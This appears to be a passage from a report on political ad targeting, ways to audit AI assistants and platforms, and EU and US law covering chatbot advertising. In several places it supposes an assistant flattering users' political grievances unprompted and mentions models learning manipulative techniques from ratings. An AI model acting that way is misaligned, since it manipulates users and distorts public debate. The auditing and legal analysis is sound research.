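ChatGPT will need an ad archive from January 2027. If the archive includes advertisers' context hints, it could reveal more than Facebook's lists of interests, because an advertiser who wants to reach people who fear newcomers has to describe them in roughly those words. The archive wouldn't show which chats the software matched to the hint.

Archives also reveal little about a company's mistakes, as an audit from the 2018 midterm elections showed. For *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (Matias, Hounsel and Feamster, 2021), seven volunteers submitted 477 advertisements that a careless reviewer might mistake for political ones. Some promoted albums by musicians who shared a surname with a candidate, and others promoted national parks or Veterans Day parades. Google blocked none of its 239, though its true error rate could still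 have been about 1 per cent given the sample size. Facebook blocked 10 of 238, or 4.2 per cent, including 17.5 per cent of those for park websites. None of the errors appeared in the archives, which listed only advertisements that the companies had published and labelled as political.

The audit measured only wrongful blocking. To find out how many forbidden advertisements got through, the researchers would have had to place real campaign advertisements. These might have influenced voters, and American law bars the researchers' non-profit university from placing them. Testing whether OpenAI's review would stop a message like "Don't go to vote" would raise a similar problem.

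### Ways to examine private conversations

Researchers can set up accounts for invented people and record what each one receives, as in the first audit of ChatGPT's advertising. But it is hard to tell whether a platform is responding to who someone is or to what that person does. If an older and a younger user see different posts, the reason may be their ages, or it may be that they clicked on different things.

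Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to simulate users in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They wrote 14 personas from census data and a survey-based typology of American voters, then gave each persona 80 accounts on X. GPT-4o chose what each account would like or follow, using the same description for all 80 of a persona's accounts. Twenty accounts gave X the persona's own details, and three other groups of 20 each gave a different age, sex or location.

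effect of a detail = average result for accounts with the detail changed − average result for accounts with it unchanged

The accounts in both groups follow the same description, so a difference between them should come from how X responds to the detail. The accounts ran for 24 days from election day in November 2024 and recorded posts appearing more than 200,000 times.

Changing a detail had little effect on average. Two of the 18 average effects were statistically significant, and neither remained so after correcting for multiple tests. But within single personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice as many as expected by chance, and they went in different directions. Morosini and colleagues conclude that an audit that reports only averages can miss unequal treatment of particular groups. They call this part of their work exploratory because each comparison had only 20 accounts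 on each side.

The audit also found that the share of toxic posts was 39 per cent higher in X's ranked feed than in its chronological one, which would mean about 5.4 per cent of posts rather than 3.9. The share was 80 per cent higher for left-leaning personas and did not differ significantly for right-leaning ones. Ranking alone may not explain the gap, because the ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The audit used only new accounts, and X may treat established users differently.

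The same design would work for an assistant. Auditors could ask it identical questions about bus routes and letters to the council from two groups of accounts, only one of which had earlier made a remark about the mine. If the answers differed between the groups in tone or politics, the remark would be the likely cause. This test could detect whether a user's grievance was shaping answers to ordinary questions, even if nobody at the company knew that it was.

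But the auditors would have to guess which grievance matters. Suppose an assistant changes its behaviour for one kind of user in fifty, as the models did in the simulation of manipulated users by Williams, Carroll and colleagues. The chance that an audit with 14 randomly chosen personas includes at least one such user is:

1 − 0.98¹⁴ ≈ 0.25

Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 150 personas. AI agents make an audit of that size affordable, which is probably their main advantage over human testers.

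Unlike audits, donated chat logs show what an assistant told real people, including people whose grievances no auditor would have thought of. The collections studied by Dash and colleagues and by Zaman and Garimella show that people will donate their logs, at least if they are paid or asked carefully. A log can't show what the assistant would have told the same person without the complaint, though researchers could remove the complaint and replay the conversation if the model is still available. People who have something to hide or strongly distrust researchers are also less likely to donate.

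Providers can see every conversation on their own services, so they could detect patterns that neither method would find. OpenAI publishes threat reports based on this kind of access, but it decides what to look for and what to publish. A provider also has less reason to report that its own training made a model flatter people's resentments than to report that a Russian customer misused the model.

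European law will let approved researchers request OpenAI's internal data to study risks to society as a whole, according to technology law specialists Vermeulen and Lemoine in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the same right to study Google's AI Overviews. Other researchers have a right only to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which would not include private chats.

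### Removing the sensitive options

Facebook began to limit targeting before most legislators did, by deleting attributes from its menu, but this remedy can be weak. In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues re-ran the targeting formulas from the 2015 to 2017 advertisements. Facebook had already withdrawn some of the attributes, but this made little difference because the remaining ones usually seemed to describe much the same people.

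After the larger removal of targeting options in January 2022, advertisers could no longer pick the most obvious labels for politics, race or religion, which made selecting an audience less convenient. But Sapiezynski and colleagues found that political advertisers heavily used the remaining stand-ins for those labels later that year. Removing options also leaves delivery optimisation in place, which can sort an audience by party even when its formula includes no political attribute.

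Regulation 2024/900 is meant to cover categories that stand in for sensitive attributes. According to its introductory notes, if the processing reveals a sensitive fact, neither the category's label nor the accuracy of the conclusion about a person matters. An interest in "Hispanidad" would probably count as data on ethnicity under that test. Facebook's category for *The Breakfast Club* is a harder case, because Facebook had not classified anyone by race and an advertiser might not have known whom it selected.

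### Three cases for the law

The rules are easiest to compare when applied to the same town, where the mine has closed and many residents blame the government. In the first case, a party pays for an advertisement beneath an assistant's answer, if the provider allows it. In the second, a campaign's own chatbot tells residents who complain that the government betrayed the town. In the third, nobody pays for the message. A man asks an ordinary assistant about his bus route, and the assistant adds that the government betrayed his town, having inferred that he would like to hear this.

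| Law | Paid advertisement | Campaign's chatbot | Ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Covered | Limits on targeting apply; labels and archives only if a paid service is involved | Not covered |
| EU Digital Services Act | Archive required; ban on sensitive targeting may not apply to ChatGPT | Not an advertisement | At most part of the provider's risk assessment |
| EU AI Act | Banned only if manipulative or exploitative, and seriously harmful | Same ban, plus duties for election systems | Same ban, but hard to prove |
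| US federal law | Sponsor's name, if it concerns an election | Some limits on calls and texts | No specific rule |
| US state law | Disclosure in some states | Must not pose as human in some states | Few rules apply |

### The EU regulation on political advertising

Under the European Union's regulation, a message is political advertising if it comes from a party, candidate or similar body, or if it is "liable and designed" to influence an election, a vote or the making of law. It must also be produced in-house, be part of a campaign, or be something people normally pay for. The rules have applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission.

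Anyone who uses personal data to target such a message online must have collected the data from the person it describes and obtained that person's explicit consent specifically for political advertising. Even with consent, they may not target people by profiling them on sensitive data, which includes political opinions, ethnic origin, religion and health.

The paid advertisement would therefore need a label, a named sponsor and an archive entry. Matching it to the current conversation might also be illegal. A man who complains about the government in a chat is expressing a political opinion, and software that uses that opinion to pick an advertisement is probably profiling him.

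If a campaign does all the work on its chatbot itself, only the regulation's limits on targeting apply. If it pays an outside firm to deliver the messages, the rules on labels and archives apply too. The limits on targeting seem to rule out choosing the betrayal message for people who sound aggrieved. A party's messages to its own members and subscribers are exempt unless the party uses their data to select who gets which message.

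Using complaints that residents volunteered can still be profiling, according to Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, because European law defines profiling by what a system does with personal data, regardless of how it got them. They report that some legal scholars hold that using volunteered data is not profiling, and the campaign might make the same argument. The first reading is more convincing here, because a chatbot that classes someone as aggrieved in order to choose a message is evaluating that person, even if the person mentioned the grievance first.

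The regulation doesn't cover an AI assistant's ordinary answer, because the answer has no sponsor and nobody designed it to influence a vote. According to the regulation's introductory notes, a message's effect alone can't show that somebody designed it for that purpose.

The regulation would have barred the Russian agency, as a foreign sponsor, from buying advertising about an election in the three months before it. But sponsors declare their own status, and a platform has to demand corrections only when a declaration is plainly wrong. A company posing as two video-makers from Atlanta would have lied on the form. Its payments in roubles might have revealed that it was Russian, and American politicians complained that they should have done so in 2016.

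Google and Meta responded by deciding to stop carrying political advertisements in the EU. Google announced its decision in November 2024, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would stop that October, blaming the new rules. Their withdrawal closes the two largest outlets for paid divisive messages, but it also closes them to honest charities and small parties. It doesn't affect free posts, which made up most of the Russian agency's work, and it gives campaigns another reason to try chatbots, which are harder for outsiders to observe.

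### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. It was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, and OpenAI had four months to comply, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). The Commission based the designation on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU.

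The act forbids advertisements that rely on profiling with sensitive data, even when people consent, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons's account of the regulators' view in *'Rigid' guidelines impact online platform advertising*. But the European Data Protection Board (2025), which coordinates national privacy regulators, describes the ban as applying to providers of online platforms, which the act defines as services that store users' material and spread it to the public. ChatGPT is designated as a search engine, and private chats aren't spread to the public. OpenAI may therefore have to publish an archive of its advertisements without being subject to the ban on sensitive targeting. The EU's general data-protection law would still restrict such targeting, but it allows people to consent.

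This act counts a message as an advertisement only if someone pays a platform to promote it. A campaign's chatbot does not qualify, because the campaign pays to use a language model rather than to have the model's provider promote a candidate.

The main rule that could limit targeting in ordinary answers is the duty to assess risks. OpenAI must examine and reduce the risks that its service poses to elections and public debate, and submit to independent audits. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that most people use ChatGPT to chat rather than to search, and that it is unclear whether these duties cover the chat function. They argue that it could count as a system related to search. If regulators agree, OpenAI would have to consider whether its assistant tells aggrieved people what they want to hear. Otherwise, the act would hardly apply to chat answers, the most private form of selection.

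### The AI Act's bans

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act applies to AI systems whether or not anyone pays for a message. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that uses deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

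The act's list of vulnerabilities includes a person's particular economic situation but not a grievance, so it may cover an unemployed miner who can't pay his rent but not a wealthy dentist who is furious about the same closure. The act also requires significant harm. Its notes mention harm to health and finances, but it is uncertain whether a hardened resentment or a changed vote would qualify. An ordinary, lawful advertisement is very unlikely to meet the test, though a chatbot that posed as a fellow miner and talked a resident into violence might.

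These bans are also the only rules here that could apply directly to a habit that nobody intended a system to learn. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training, for example because people's ratings reward them. But to prove that a particular reply used such a technique, a regulator would need to compare it with many other conversations.

The act separately treats systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, which would subject them to duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. The high-risk category would cover a campaign's chatbot but not a tool that only helps its staff organise. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties to as late as December 2027.

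### United States law

As of late 2026, no federal statute restricts the use of personal data to choose who receives a political message. Federal election rules require many paid online advertisements about candidates to name their sponsor, but not to disclose their audience. The rules largely exclude advertisements that discuss an issue without urging a vote. Matias and colleagues explain that regulators found these issue advertisements so hard to define that in 2018 they neither restricted them nor required funding disclosure, although the Russian agency had relied on them heavily. Foreigners may not spend money to influence American elections, but a federal court held in 2011 that this ban does not cover issue advertising.

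The advertisement in the first case would therefore have to name its sponsor if it supported a candidate, but perhaps not if it only attacked the closure of the mine. In the second case, telephone law matters more than election law. Campaigns need consent to send texts with automatic dialling equipment, which may help explain why a person usually sends the first text before the AI takes over. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices, so campaigns also need consent for most AI calls to mobile phones. Neither rule limits what a chatbot may infer about a person who answers.

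State laws add further rules, which vary by state. California forbids using a bot to influence a vote while misleading people about whether it is a bot. The law applies to websites and apps but may not cover text messages. It also does not stop people from using a chatbot that is disclosed as a bot to tailor arguments to each person's grievances. Washington State requires companies that sell political advertising to disclose, on request, which audiences an advertisement targeted and reached. A judge fined Meta $24.7 million in 2022 for repeatedly failing to comply.

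About twenty U.S. states have general privacy laws. Virginia's law, which several others resemble, lets people opt out of targeted advertising but defines it as advertising based on their activity across unrelated websites and apps. An ad that ChatGPT selects based on a person's chats with it would not count. Virginia's list of sensitive data also leaves out political opinions.

Stricter American laws would have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of speech. In 2019 a federal appeals court stopped Maryland from making newspapers publish details of the political advertisements on their websites. An AI assistant's ordinary answer about politics would probably be even harder to regulate, because it is not an advertisement.

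### Objections from both sides

Small groups often need to target their messages for good reasons. Suppose a charity wants to tell former miners with lung disease that parliament will soon vote on their compensation. Under the EU regulation, this message is political advertising because it is meant to influence a law. Selecting people by illness means profiling them on health data, so the charity would instead have to pay to reach the whole town or rely on its existing subscribers. The encyclopaedia article *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* reports warnings that the regulation may discourage speech about abortion and domestic violence while legislation is being debated, and that it burdens smaller organisations most.

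The 2018 audit partly supports this objection. Facebook blocked about 11 per cent of the advertisements for parks and parades but about 1 per cent of those for albums, so its errors fell mainly on civic messages. According to the regulation's own notes, targeting can help to inform citizens. Still, much of the outreach in Europe was lost because Google and Meta chose to refuse all political advertising, which the regulation does not require.

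Other critics think the rules cover too little. Over ten days, Solarova and colleagues compared three pairs of simulated TikTok accounts, each made up of a minor and an adult with the same interests. TikTok complied with the Digital Services Act by not matching its formal advertisements to the minors' interests. But it did match promotional videos for which it received no payment, and it did so five to eight times as strongly as it matched formal advertisements to the adults' interests. With only three pairs, the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers want European law to define advertising by its commercial purpose, so that it covers promotions by influencers and brands as well as advertisements that a platform sells.

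That would not be enough for conversations with AI assistants, where a message may have no buyer or commercial purpose. A definition that covered ordinary answers would also cover much useful help. A man who asks for a letter to the council about his bus route wants the assistant to use his complaint, and a ban on adapting answers to political grievances would make the letter worse. The law would have to distinguish using his grievance to do what he asked from using it for something he didn't ask for, and a regulator could seldom tell which had happened without reading the conversation.
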